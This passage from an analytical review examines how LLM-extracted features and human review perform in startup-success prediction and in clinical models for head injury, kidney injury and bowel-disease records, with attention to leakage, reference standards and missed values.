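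This design is also expensive, since asking 43 questions about each of 4,500 founders requires 193,500 LLM answers. Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) add in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* that an LLM may answer the same question about the same founder differently from one run to the next, but they did not measure how often this happens.

They instead had GPT-5.2 write each rule once, as a line of code that software then applied to the structured fields in VCBench. One rule, for example, checks whether a founder attended a top-50 university and had previously sold a company or taken one public. The code gives the same answer every time. An expert who reads 30 rules has checked the logic behind 135,000 values, although any errors in the underlying fields would remain.

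The first round of rules had a precision of 30.6%. The LLM then received feedback on where the rules had failed and wrote 30 more, which raised precision to 37.5% but lowered recall from 21.0% to 16.3%. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Mahesh and colleagues selected the rules using the outcomes of all 4,500 founders, including the ones they later tested the model on.

Other researchers have built models without an LLM. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) describes a model with 42 features calculated from the same structured fields. The model runs on a laptop in under two minutes, with no LLM fees. *When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) uses 28 such features. The table compares these models with GPT-4o, which read each profile and predicted the outcome directly. F0.5 combines precision and recall, giving precision more weight.

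| Method on VCBench | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads each profile | 29.1% | 16.2% | 25.1% |
| LLM writes rules as code, first round | 30.6% | 21.0% | 27.7% |
| LLM writes rules as code, second round | 37.5% | 16.3% | 25.0% |
| No LLM, 42 features | 25.1% | 23.5% | 24.6% |
| No LLM, 28 features | 32.8% | 18.0% | 28.1% |

The tests used different parts of the dataset, so small differences in score mean little. The models without an LLM are clearly competitive with these LLM-based designs, but they are not the best. Ihlamur lists a leading score of 36.6% for a method that trains an LLM by reinforcement learning.

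*Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* also states in its abstract that the model is roughly 13 times better than the average venture capital fund. This figure appears to be the model's precision on VCBench, where 9% of founders succeed, divided by the real-world success rate of 1.9%. The model's precision is 2.8 times VCBench's own base rate. At a base rate of 1.9%, its precision would be about 6%, close to the 5.6% that Chen and colleagues give for top venture capital firms.

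Ihlamur also tested whether LLM-generated features improved predictions. Claude Haiku, a small LLM from Anthropic, extracted nine features from the prose version of each profile, including the depth of the founder's expertise and signs of conviction. Adding them barely changed the F0.5 score, from 25.4% to 25.3%, even though they accounted for 26% of the prediction model's total feature importance. A feature can therefore rank highly without improving predictions, which is a reason for caution about the feature rankings that Kumar and colleagues present as drivers of success.

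The test was hard for the LLM because VCBench generates the prose from the same structured fields that the other 28 features use. Profiles and pitches that people write themselves may contain more information. Without LLM features, Kumar and colleagues' model had a precision of 36% and a recall of 26%, not far from the results in the table. With LLM features, its precision rose to 82%, far above that of any method in the table. Richer text may explain the increase, but the LLM may also have remembered outcomes or used later information. Scoring the same founders from anonymised profiles would help to separate these explanations, as would testing only on companies that succeeded after the LLM's training data ended.

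### Scores with no fact to check against

A reviewer can check a founder's degree or previous company sale against public records. But if an LLM rates skill relevance as 3 and a reviewer would have given it a 2, no record can show which score is right. The LLM's score can only be compared with other experts' scores, so agreement between experts limits the accuracy that a check can demonstrate. If two experts give the same score to 70% of founders, an LLM that matches one of them 70% of the time has done as well as the second expert. A higher figure might only mean that the LLM shares the first expert's scoring habits.

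Experienced investors often disagree about the same startup. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, studied more than 18,500 scores that staff at a US venture capital firm gave to over 7,000 startups applying to its training and investment programme. Staff who saw identical application materials gave very different scores. If the firm had used only the lowest score at the first stage, almost half of the companies it chose might never have reached an interview.

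Some of this disagreement was systematic. Judges who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or schooling gave scores 8% to 11% higher in the first stage, and their scores predicted the company's later performance less well. Averaging several judges' scores would not remove a bias that most of them share. Group interviews and discussion reduced the bias and led to better investments, but they take several people's time for each startup.

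*DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) describes a system tried by a UK investment fund, in which an LLM reads a startup's pitch and rates it from 0 to 100 in six categories. As a partial solution to the lack of human checks, software caps the score for four factual categories, such as market and finances, when the LLM finds no outside evidence for them. The founder score has no cap because outside evidence can rarely settle it, yet it carries the largest weight in the result, 2 out of a total of 9.

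Analysts at the fund do check the system's reports. In a test on 20 applications, total time per application fell from 44.7 minutes to 18.9, including verification and corrections. Two reviewers found that the sources fully supported 84% of 240 cited claims, and 70% of the reports needed at least one correction. At 18.9 minutes each, reviewing all 10,825 founders in the study by Kumar and colleagues would take about 3,400 hours. Reviewing a random sample of 400 would take about 126 hours and could show how often the factual features are wrong.

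Checking old cases can also leak the outcome to the reviewer, because successful companies leave more evidence. Tang and Carson found outside support for 64% of the factual categories among investments that later more than doubled in value, compared with 38% among those the fund wrote off. A human reviewer searching the web today would find the same imbalance and might also recognise the founder. Reviewers of past cases therefore need anonymised profiles and sources from before the investment decision, just as the LLM does.

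A team could avoid some of the subjectivity by replacing "domain expertise" with the number of years a founder worked in the startup's industry and whether the founder's degree is in a related field, both of which a reviewer can look up. For judgements that can't be replaced with facts like these, the team could have the LLM score each founder twice, once with names and once without. A score that rises when the name is included needs a closer look, even if nobody knows the correct score.

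## Head injury and kidney injury: experts review the feature definitions

Kumar and colleagues reported no human check of their founder features. Clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) checked the features of two medical models, but they reviewed the questions and left most of the answers to the LLM. Feng and colleagues call this method HACHI (Human+Agent Co-design for Healthcare Instruments). They posted a preprint in January 2026 and published the study in June with some revised results.

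### Two loops, one for the LLM and one for the experts

In the inner loop, an LLM agent builds a model from a fixed number of yes/no questions:

1. The LLM lists short phrases that describe each patient, with synonyms and broader terms.
2. A simple statistical model finds the phrases most associated with the outcome.
3. The LLM uses these phrases and its medical knowledge to write a first set of questions, then answers them for every patient. Software fits a logistic regression to the answers.
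4. The agent sets one question aside, finds phrases that explain what the other questions miss, and proposes several replacements.
5. The LLM answers the candidate questions for every patient. If the best candidate gives a higher AUC than the current question on a separate group of patients, it takes that question's place.

The agent repeats the last two steps ten times, taking the questions in turn. The instructions require at least six candidates each time, so one run on 800 patients produces at least 48,000 answers.

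Clinicians and data scientists run the outer loop, and each cycle of it is called a round. A web page shows them the final questions, the weights, the LLM's answers for each patient and the cases the model got wrong. They can then rewrite the instructions, change which patients are in the data, or change the rule for choosing questions, and run the search again.

### Head injury: four rounds

The head injury data came from the emergency departments of two children's hospital campuses, Oakland and Mission Bay. The team selected 400 children with a traumatic brain injury and 400 without one. One paediatric emergency doctor, one clinical data analyst and three data scientists reviewed the results.

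The model can use only what doctors know before the CT scan, so the team kept only the history and examination section of the doctors' notes. They kept triage and nursing notes only if they were timestamped before the scan.

| Round | The five features, with their weights | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of consciousness (2.70), brain bleed (1.74), neurological event (1.58), note mentions Glasgow Coma Scale (1.23), seizure-free (1.10) | 0.92, or 0.88 on cleaned data |
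| 2 | Loss of consciousness (3.46), normal Glasgow Coma Scale score and aged 2 or over (1.50), convulsions (1.04), altered mental state (0.82), normal cranial nerves (−0.65) | 0.90 |
| 3 | Loss of consciousness (4.34), history of mild brain injury (1.41), swelling at the back of the head (1.21), vision changes (1.07), memory intact (−0.53) | 0.90 |
| 4 | Loss of consciousness (1.58), altered mental state (0.73), headache (0.25), head trauma (0.08), walks normally (−0.22) | 0.91 |

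The first model's AUC of 0.92 surprised the team, and two of its questions worried them. One asked only whether the note contained a score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, so it captured how doctors write notes rather than the child's condition. The other was about "brain bleed", which doctors usually learn about from the scan itself.

The team traced the mentions of brain bleeds to two sources. Half of the affected children had come from another emergency department and already had a diagnosis or scan results. For others, staff had added scan results to notes timestamped before the scan was ordered, so the notes passed the filter. The team removed both groups, which left 304 of the 400 injured children. They kept the other transferred children because many arrive at Oakland without a diagnosis or a scan, and the model is meant for such patients.

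On the cleaned data, the Round 1 model's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, so leakage had added about 0.04 to the first result. The Round 2 model reached 0.90 on the same patients, a small gain. The preprint had compared 0.90 with the original 0.92 and described a small drop.

A different fault appeared in Round 2, where a normal coma score in a child aged 2 or over multiplied the estimated odds of brain injury by about 4.5 instead of lowering them. How doctors write notes may again be the reason. They may be more likely to record a score when they are worried, and a "no" to this question covers children with no recorded score as well as those with abnormal scores. Round 1 had a similar problem, since being seizure-free raised the estimated risk, but the team's account first mentions this kind of problem after Round 2.

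For Round 3, the data scientists added a rule that a question could enter the model only if its weight had the sign the LLM expected on medical grounds. The AUC stayed at 0.90. The rule made the model easier to believe, but it discards badly measured features without fixing how they are measured.

The team then calculated the AUC for each campus separately and found 0.93 at Oakland and 0.71 at Mission Bay. This gap was not visible in the overall AUC because Oakland supplied three times as many patients. If both campuses had the same share of injured children, only one in 16 of the pairs used to calculate the overall AUC would consist of two Mission Bay patients. Raising Mission Bay's AUC from 0.71 to 0.93 would then add only about 0.014 to the overall AUC, unless comparisons between the campuses also improved.

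Loss of consciousness separated injured from uninjured children well at Oakland but not at Mission Bay. This made sense to the clinicians because Oakland is a trauma referral centre with sicker patients, while Mission Bay sees a broader group. In Round 4 the team weighted the campuses equally, so each Mission Bay child counted about three times as much as before. The weight for loss of consciousness fell from 4.34 to 1.58, so a "yes" multiplied the odds by about 5 instead of 77.

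Mission Bay's AUC rose to 0.86 (0.80 in the preprint), while Oakland's stayed at 0.93. Neither Mission Bay figure is precise. If all 400 uninjured children stayed in the data, Mission Bay had about 176 patients. Even if the test set included all of them, the standard error of an AUC of 0.71 would be about 0.04 by Hanley and McNeil's formula, and a test set a quarter of that size would double it. The gap between the campuses in Round 3 is probably real, but the size of the improvement is much less certain.

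The final model still includes a question about head trauma, even though all the children were there for a suspected head injury. The team read the LLM's answers and found that about 5% of children had no reliable history, for example because nobody saw what happened. The LLM's original instructions were to avoid questions that almost always get a "yes", and this one gets a "yes" 95% of the time. Its weight is only 0.08, so it does no harm but barely improves the predictions.

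### How much the head injury model improved

On the cleaned data, three rounds of expert feedback raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. The gain looks larger at a threshold that a hospital might use. In the preprint, Feng and colleagues set each model to catch about 90% of brain injuries, and specificity rose from 48% in Round 1 to 62%, 75% and finally 81% in Round 4. Among 100 uninjured children, the number flagged for a scan would fall from 52 to 19. However, the confidence intervals for specificity are very wide, at 15% to 91% for Round 1 and 55% to 88% for Round 4.

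The team also compared HACHI with PECARN, the rule doctors most often use for this decision. When an LLM extracted PECARN's features from the same notes, the rule had an AUC of 0.75 and caught 94% of injuries with a specificity of 56%. The comparison is a little unfair to PECARN, whose designers wanted it to miss almost no injuries. A model that catches 91% of injuries misses nine of every 100 injured children, and many emergency doctors would not rely on it to skip a scan.

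In a second comparison, the team imitated an expert who lists risk factors once and never revises the list. They got the list from OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches the medical literature, and the resulting model had an AUC of 0.85. HACHI's AUC was already higher than that in its first round, without expert feedback.

### Kidney injury: a missing category and vague questions

The second model predicts whether an adult will develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within a week of general surgery. The data covered 1,600 patients, half of whom developed the injury. The LLM read the notes that anaesthetists wrote before the operation. An anaesthetist, a data analyst and two data scientists reviewed ten questions per round.

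| Round | Change | AUC, 2016 to March 2024 | AUC, April to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Default instructions | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Surgical risk factors added | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 3 | Precise definitions required | 0.73 | 0.76 |

In Round 1, the LLM found known risk factors such as diabetes and poor kidney function but nothing about the operation, because the developers' default instructions had told it to consider only the patient's characteristics. The team noted that the type of surgery often matters more than these characteristics, and the anaesthetist suggested factors such as the length of the operation and whether the patient was coming from intensive care. Round 2, which included surgical factors, brought the largest gain in either project.

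Some of the new questions, such as "high-risk surgery" and "heart disease", were too vague for two clinicians to answer the same way. Another was about the need for a blood transfusion during surgery, which nobody can know for certain beforehand. In Round 3 the team required examples in each definition. Heart failure, with reduced pumping function as an example, replaced "heart disease". The transfusion question was dropped, and *anticipated* blood loss became part of the definition of high-risk surgery. The anaesthetist also asked for medications to be included, but none of the final ten questions was specifically about them.

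Feng and colleagues suggest that precise definitions raised the AUC by making the LLM's answers more consistent. The results for later patients do not support this, because their AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.76. Precise definitions may still be useful, since clinicians who use the model need to agree on what a question means. The evidence for adding surgery is much stronger, because the benefit appears in both periods.

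The final model beat the Kheterpal model, an established risk score for general surgery, which had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.66 on the main data. The model using OpenEvidence's one-off list of 30 features did better, at 0.70, but fell to 0.67 on the later patients. None of these models separates patients well. When HACHI's model catches 92% of kidney injuries, its specificity is only 31%, so it also flags more than two-thirds of the patients who won't develop one.

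### The hours spent and the values left unchecked

The reviews took one to two hours per round, or three to eight hours for each model. UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026) contrasts this with a process that often takes months. If all five members of the head injury team attended every meeting, their reviews took 20 to 40 person-hours in total. This excludes the time spent extracting the data, tracing the transferred children and writing the code for the new rules.

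Experts save time by reviewing feature definitions instead of individual values because there are far fewer definitions. The final kidney model has ten definitions and 16,000 values, and checking every value would take about 267 hours at one minute each.

Reviewers cannot tell from the definitions which notes the LLM misread. Feng and colleagues rely mainly on earlier studies, in which GPT models extracted medical concepts well, to support the accuracy of the answers, and they acknowledge that LLMs differ. Reviewers can open a patient's notes beside the LLM's answers on the web page, as they did for "head trauma", but in a few hours they can check only a small selection.

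The page prioritizes patients for whom the model was wrong. This is a sensible way to find misread notes but a poor way to find leakage, because leaked information makes predictions right. A child whose notes already contained the scan result would rank near the bottom. The list of features exposed the problem in Round 1, and a reviewer who checked only the failed predictions could easily have missed it.

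Feng and colleagues propose that clinicians answer the questions themselves when the model is in use, which would remove the LLM's errors from live predictions. But the weights would then be fitted to the LLM's answers and applied to the clinicians' answers, the mismatch that Luijken and colleagues simulated. The questions would also differ slightly, because the LLM records whether the note mentions a headache, while a doctor at the bedside can ask the child.

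The weights also come from data in which half of the patients had the outcome. For kidney injury, the true rate after surgery is between 2% and 25%. At a hospital where the rate was 10%, a patient whom the unadjusted model puts at 50% would have a risk of about 10%. A hospital should not use the raw percentages, but statisticians can easily correct them once they know the local rate.

### No comparison without the experts

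HACHI's results improved over rounds in which experts gave feedback. To show that the experts caused the improvement, the team would have needed a second group of runs with the same number of rounds but no experts, perhaps with another LLM as reviewer, and they did not include one. There is some evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the agent needed longer to search: Feng and colleagues report in the preprint that more than ten iterations did not significantly improve the AUC.

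An automated search can do well when the data are clean. Several of the same researchers had earlier built BC-LLM, the method behind HACHI's inner loop. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024), they tested it on a simulated outcome that depended on five social facts in patients' notes, such as unemployment. With 400 patients, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a model given the true questions from the start. The experts in the UCSF projects solved problems with mislabelling, leakage and a category missing from the instructions, none of which occurred in the simulation.

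*Human-Guided Agentic AI for Multimodal Clinical Prediction* (Pulavarthy, Muthyala and colleagues, 2026) does compare human guidance with automated baselines, though on a different kind of task. The team, from Indiana University, entered a competition to predict readmissions, emergency costs and readiness for discharge. It credits human decisions with a cumulative gain of 0.065 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. For readmission, the agent's first attempt scored 0.846, and a second attempt under human direction scored 0.896. But the agent did not get a second attempt without human direction. For discharge, its baseline used only two features and ignored the vital signs, so almost any revision would have helped.

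Members of the HACHI team write in *More Than "Means to an End"* (Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) that the benefit of involving experts has been difficult to quantify, partly because open-ended projects have no agreed correct answer. They also note that HACHI lets reviewers change the general instructions but not edit a definition directly, so a clinician who dislikes one word can't be sure that the next search will fix it.

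There are other reasons for a new hospital to expect weaker results than these studies report. The reviewers saw the model's performance on held-out patients after each round and then changed the method, so those patients were no longer a fully independent test. This matters most for Mission Bay. The later kidney patients are a fairer test, because the team assembled that group separately. Both projects took place at one institution, and each team had one doctor, who is also a co-author of the study. Feng and colleagues say that future work should test whether different teams get reproducible results. All the data were retrospective, and UCSF says that tests in clinical practice are still to come.

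### Could software have found the same faults?

Feng and colleagues argue that a purely automated pipeline would have missed the leakage, the writing habits and the difference between campuses. That is true of the pipeline they ran, but some of these faults are easy to test for.

The campus gap is the clearest case. A few lines of code can calculate the AUC for each site, so the team could have had that figure in Round 1. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check in an automated audit of clinical models. Across 12 Chinese hospitals, the overall AUC was 0.925 and the worst hospital's was 0.866. Software can report the gap, but people still have to decide what to do about it. Weighting two campuses equally is a choice about fairness, and building a separate model for each would also have been reasonable.

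Wrong signs are nearly as easy to catch, since software only has to compare each weight with the expected direction. HACHI's Round 3 rule did this with the directions the LLM expected. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports a harder test, in which the auditor could see only a model's predictions. Each of 24 stroke models had one planted flaw, and GPT-6 Astra found it in 69 of 72 runs. It missed only a reversed risk factor with a small effect. A script written for these kinds of flaw found all 24.

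The LLM also made many false or trivial reports. Of the 1,089 that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the check they had set in advance. Most of those described real but small effects, but 15% of the 1,089 matched nothing in the model. An expert with two hours per round could spend much of that time on such reports, so software should filter them first. This kind of audit would also have missed the Mission Bay problem, because an auditor that sees only predictions cannot tell how often they are right.

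The missing surgical factors did not necessarily require expert review either. OpenEvidence's list gave the same AUC as Round 2 on the main kidney data, so a literature search before the first round might have supplied much of what was missing. Frequent disagreement between two LLMs answering the same question for the same patients could reveal a vague definition, but experts would still have to write a better one.

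Leakage is the hardest fault to check for automatically. When Bao and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to build the most accurate model for deaths in hospital, it chose features from after the prediction time in all ten runs. When they told it to predict at admission, it chose no such features in any run. HACHI's Round 1 instructions asked for signs of brain injury and did not mention the CT scan, so adding a sentence about the scan might have kept "brain bleed" out of the model.

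Bao and colleagues also wrote a program that checks when each feature's source data became available. It caught every leak in a test of 90 examples, even under misleading names, but it relies on the declared times being correct. At UCSF, some notes with valid timestamps still contained the scan result. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) likewise criticizes timestamp filters and the deletion of telltale words because they stop obvious leakage but do not systematically detect indirect signs. Human authors miss leakage too. Ramadan and colleagues found 37 published models that used codes from after discharge.

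An instruction to avoid "brain bleed" would also have left the 96 injured children in the data. Their notes could still have made the task too easy through other questions, and the team would have lost the clue that led them to these children. Sivaraman and colleagues think the team might have caught the problem earlier if AI had helped extract the data and made the timing of each note visible to everyone. An LLM could search every note, whatever its timestamp, for scan results before the first round. The UCSF team had their agent remove such patients in Round 2, after the doctors and data scientists worked out what to look for.

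## Bowel disease records: clinicians correct every extracted value

In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) at Mount Sinai in New York had clinicians check every value that an LLM extracted from patients' notes, and compared this with abstraction by hand. At UCSF, by contrast, clinicians reviewed the questions and read only a few of the answers.

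Inflammatory bowel disease, which includes Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, can raise the risk of bowel cancer. Mount Sinai keeps a research database of 1,716 patients under surveillance, which junior doctors filled in by hand. The team recreated part of that database but did not fit a prediction model. The variables include family history of cancer and earlier dysplasia (abnormal cells that can become cancerous), which are typical inputs to a cancer risk model.

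### A value, a quotation and a link to the note

A typical patient in the study had 279 notes of about 1,500 characters each, or roughly 70,000 words. The LLM was MedGemma, an open model from Google that ran on the hospital's own computers. It read the notes in chunks, each accompanied by the patient's age and sex, a definition of each variable and a list of permitted values. It returned each value it found with a quotation and the note's identifier. Software then merged the answers from all the chunks using a fixed rule for each variable.

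Extraction runs in two stages. The first covers variables that apply to everyone. Rules then determine which further questions are relevant, so the LLM doesn't look for details of cancer treatment in a patient who never had cancer. This saves computing time, but one omission can cause several more. If the first stage misses a patient's cancer, the second stage skips the questions that depend on it.

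The review screen shows one patient at a time. For each variable, the clinician sees the definition, the LLM's value and a timeline of the notes behind it. Clicking a note opens the full text with the relevant passage highlighted. The timeline matters because a genuine quotation can be out of date, as when an old note lists a current smoker as a non-smoker.

In *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues (2026) also required a quotation for every score that Microsoft Copilot extracted from the notes of 26 arthritis patients. Copilot's pain scores matched the human consensus in 72 of 78 cases, and it found one score that the human reviewers had missed.

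### Four participants, 80 reviews

Neuse and colleagues wrote their prompts using 150 patients and tested the system on 38 others. Two residents, a fellow and a medical student each reviewed 20 patients, ten by hand and ten by correcting the LLM's output. Eight of each reviewer's 20 patients were the same for all four reviewers.

| | By hand | Correcting the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per patient | 9.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
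| Answers that matched the reference standard | 142 of 207 (68%) | 185 of 207 (89%) |
| Median time for date of diagnosis | 65 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Median time for earlier dysplasia | 28 seconds | 8 seconds |

After the team corrected for making 30 comparisons, only the two variables in the table showed a clear time saving. The LLM made no clear difference to speed for easy items such as smoking history. Most of the benefit seems to come from clinicians not having to search the records.

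The accuracy gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Neuse and colleagues report a gain of 21.3 percentage points, although the counts in their table give 20.8. They also print two 95% confidence intervals, 10.2 to 31.6 points in the text and 7.5 to 31.5 in a figure caption, both of which exclude zero. However, the 207 answers in each group came from only 40 patient reviews by the same four people, so one unusually careful or careless participant could shift the result considerably.

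The variables always appeared in the same order for both methods. This shouldn't favour either method, but tiredness would always have affected the same variables. The order in which participants used the two methods matters more, and Neuse and colleagues do not report it. If the manual reviews came first, participants would have been more practised by the time they used the LLM. The study also excluded the fifth of patients with the most documentation and the fifth with the least, so it does not show how well either method works on the longest records.

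### How much did the clinicians add?

The 89% is the joint result of the LLM and a clinician. The team does not report the LLM's uncorrected accuracy on the same 207 answers, so readers cannot tell how much the clinician contributed.

The researchers tested the LLM alone on 12 variables and found an average accuracy of 69.3%. That average counts three variables as 0% because the LLM extracted nothing for them. Over the other nine, the mean is about 92%, which is higher than the 89% with a clinician. The gap between 69.3% and 89% is therefore weak evidence that the clinicians corrected many errors.

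Neither average is a fair baseline. Leaving out three variables excludes the LLM's worst failures, while scoring them as zero treats every blank as wrong, even when it is correct, as for a patient with no family history of cancer. The user study also covered a different mix of variables. The clinicians may therefore have fixed many errors or hardly any.

Neuse and colleagues are also inconsistent about which variables failed. In the text they name disease behaviour, disease location and family history of cancer, but their table gives disease behaviour an accuracy of 68% and leaves personal cancer history blank instead. They later cite family history of cancer as a variable for which the LLM helps clinicians by showing them what it has already extracted, which seems inconsistent with a benchmark in which the LLM extracted nothing for that variable.

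A study of eye surgery at Columbia University has the missing comparison. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)*, extracted 16 variables for each of 91 patients in three ways:

| Method | Accuracy | Average time per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 82.3% | 25.2 minutes |
| LLM alone | 94.3% | 80 seconds |
| Clinician with the LLM's output | 97.1% | 8.8 minutes |

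Most of the improvement over manual review came from the LLM. The clinician then roughly halved the error rate, from 5.7% to 2.9%, a net correction of about 40 of some 1,460 values. The reviews took 13.5 hours, or about 20 minutes of a clinician's time per net correction.

The LLM's score in this study may be inflated. The Columbia team fine-tuned the model on notes from their own institution, including notes on the same operation from overlapping years, so the training data may have included some of the test patients.

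### The human baseline and the human reference

Almost a third of the manual answers at Mount Sinai were wrong by the study's own measure, although manual abstraction is often called the gold standard. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies published between 1978 and 2008 and found an average error rate of 6.6% for abstraction from medical records, with a range of 0.7% to 27.8%. The Mount Sinai rate is above that range, but the comparison is rough because differences in how researchers count errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more.

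Time pressure is a likely reason. Nobody can read 70,000 words in 9.4 minutes, so the participants must have searched the record and stopped when they found a plausible answer. Neuse and colleagues give the same explanation for the low accuracy on facts that appear in only a few notes.

Manual entry can be much more accurate than this. In *Validation of a nationwide clinical quality registry* (2026), a researcher compared 4,860 values in a Dutch cancer registry with the patients' records and found discrepancies in 1.5%. A hospital with data of that quality could gain at most 1.5 percentage points from an LLM, rather than 21.

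The reference standard has errors of its own. At Mount Sinai, a single experienced clinician set it. Neuse and colleagues checked it against cases where two raters had independently given the same answer, which happened 70% of the time. The reference matched the shared answer in 81% of those cases. In the rest, about 13% of all comparisons, either both raters had made the same mistake or the reference was wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, the team state that the reference matched the shared answer every time, which contradicts the 81% figure if both describe the same cases.

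These errors probably don't explain the LLM's advantage. A clinician who builds a reference by searching the record is likely to miss some of the same obscure mentions as the manual group, which would favour that group. The errors do make the percentages less trustworthy.

*Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* (Borcard, Calek and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a reference can matter. The Charlson index adds up points for a patient's illnesses and is widely used to predict death. Three raters practised on 100 cases and then independently scored 200 patients. Any two raters gave exactly the same score for 84% to 89% of patients, and the three settled their differences to produce a consensus.

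GPT-5, working without the raters' written guidelines, disagreed with the consensus on 51 patients, for an apparent accuracy of 74.5%. When the raters re-examined those cases, they sided with GPT-5 in 17 and with their own consensus in 22. The other 12 had no definite answer, for example because the record mentioned kidney disease without its stage. Crediting GPT-5 with the 17 raises its accuracy to 83%.

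That correction is incomplete because the raters knew which score was GPT-5's and did not reread the 149 cases where its score agreed with theirs. Both scores could be wrong in some of those cases.

### Why omissions are harder to catch than wrong entries

Wrong entries are easier for a reviewer to catch than missing ones. If the LLM records "current smoker" and the highlighted sentence reads "father was a heavy smoker", a clinician can spot the mistake in seconds. When the LLM misses a fact, there is no sentence to highlight, so the reviewer can't tell from the blank whether the fact is absent from the record or appears in the 200th note.

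Far, Ayati and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models can Identify the Presence of MASH*, provide figures that show how lopsided this can be. They asked two LLMs whether each of 150 clinic notes documented MASH, a liver disease linked to obesity and diabetes. Their percentages imply these counts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| | MASH documented | MASH not documented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude answers "yes" | 44 | 2 | 46 |
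| Claude answers "no" | 20 | 84 | 104 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

A reviewer who checked only the 46 positive answers would find two errors and might conclude that the LLM was about 96% accurate. The other 20 errors are among the 104 notes that this reviewer would not check. GPT-4o's errors were more balanced, with seven omissions and five false entries.

The same study also used LLMs to extract liver stiffness, which doctors measure with a type of ultrasound. Far and colleagues manually reviewed every patient for whom an LLM had found a measurement, and GPT-4o was right for 99.3% of the 149 patients for whom it had found one. But this review could not reveal measurements that the LLMs had missed among the remaining patients, who made up most of the cohort of 493. The team then used the extracted values to model the risk of death or liver failure, so that analysis left out anyone whose measurement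 the LLM had missed.

People also miss values. *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* (2025), a study of breast cancer records, found no errors in 900 manually entered data points and 83 discrepancies in 900 from an LLM. But the manual data lacked a tumour size for 20.5% of patients, compared with 5.9% in the LLM's data. The LLM omitted the cancer stage more often, for 12.2% of patients compared with 3.1%. The two methods covered different groups of patients, so some of these values may have been missing from the records themselves. Still, the results suggest that an LLM and a person could each supply values the other missed, provided that the person does not start from the LLM's list.

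People who start from a list of suggestions can overlook what it omits. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 medical students and recent graduates to mark and label every medical term in a set of hospital notes. In one round, software had already marked about three-quarters of the terms for most participants. Those participants typically found 58% of the terms the software had missed, while people who worked without suggestions found 74%.

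Only three people worked without suggestions in that round, so the change within each person is stronger evidence. Among participants who received suggestions, the share of unmarked terms they found fell by an average of 12 percentage points from their own earlier work, while those without suggestions improved slightly. The participants who received suggestions did not notice the drop, and all of them believed the suggestions had made the remaining terms easier to find. They were better at catching visible mistakes, and the typical participant accepted only 17% of the wrong labels. The software was much simpler than an LLM, but the loss of attention probably doesn't depend on what produces the suggestions.

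The Mount Sinai screen is vulnerable to the same problem. Neuse and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can't see a value the LLM misses, and they recommend letting reviewers fill in missed values. That would help a clinician who already suspects that something is missing, but it wouldn't show anyone where to look.

Levy and colleagues suggest a stronger remedy, in which one person works without suggestions and a second then uses the software's output to add whatever the first missed. This would protect against omissions by both the human and the LLM, but would lose most of the time saved.

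The Mount Sinai screen does not prompt clinicians to question a blank field for earlier dysplasia, even though a risk model that treats the blank as a "no" would lower the patient's estimated risk.

### What full review costs as the database grows

The Mount Sinai times allow a simple projection of the clinician hours needed to review every patient:

| Patients | By hand, 9.4 minutes each | With the LLM, 3.6 minutes each |
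|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 157 hours | 60 hours |
| 10,000 | 1,567 hours | 600 hours |
| 100,000 | 15,667 hours | 6,000 hours |

The LLM cuts the work by 62% regardless of database size, but the hours still grow in direct proportion to the number of patients. A hospital that used the LLM to expand its database from 1,000 patients to about 2,600 would again need the original 157 hours. At 100,000 patients, assisted review would occupy one clinician for about three and a half years, assuming 1,700 working hours a year. No design in which a clinician spends several minutes per patient checking every value can achieve the 48-fold saving that the Stanford team reported for prostate cancer.

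The real totals would probably be higher than those in the table. The projection uses medians, and a few very long reviews raise the average without affecting the median. The projection also leaves out the patients with the longest records, the work of building the system and the cost of running it.

The time saved also depends on how hard the information is to find. LLMs help less when researchers extract data from published studies, which are much shorter and better organised than a patient's record. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, LLM assistance cut the time per task by 27% and raised accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85. A randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (2026), found a time saving of about 23% that was not statistically significant.

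LLMs read notes faster than people and at far lower cost. Far and colleagues report that manual reviewers processed about 20 notes an hour, while the LLMs processed more than 1,000. Extracting one variable from one note cost about $0.012 with GPT-4o and $0.014 with Claude. A clinician working at the manual reviewers' pace would spend three minutes on a note, which would cost $3 at an illustrative $60 an hour.

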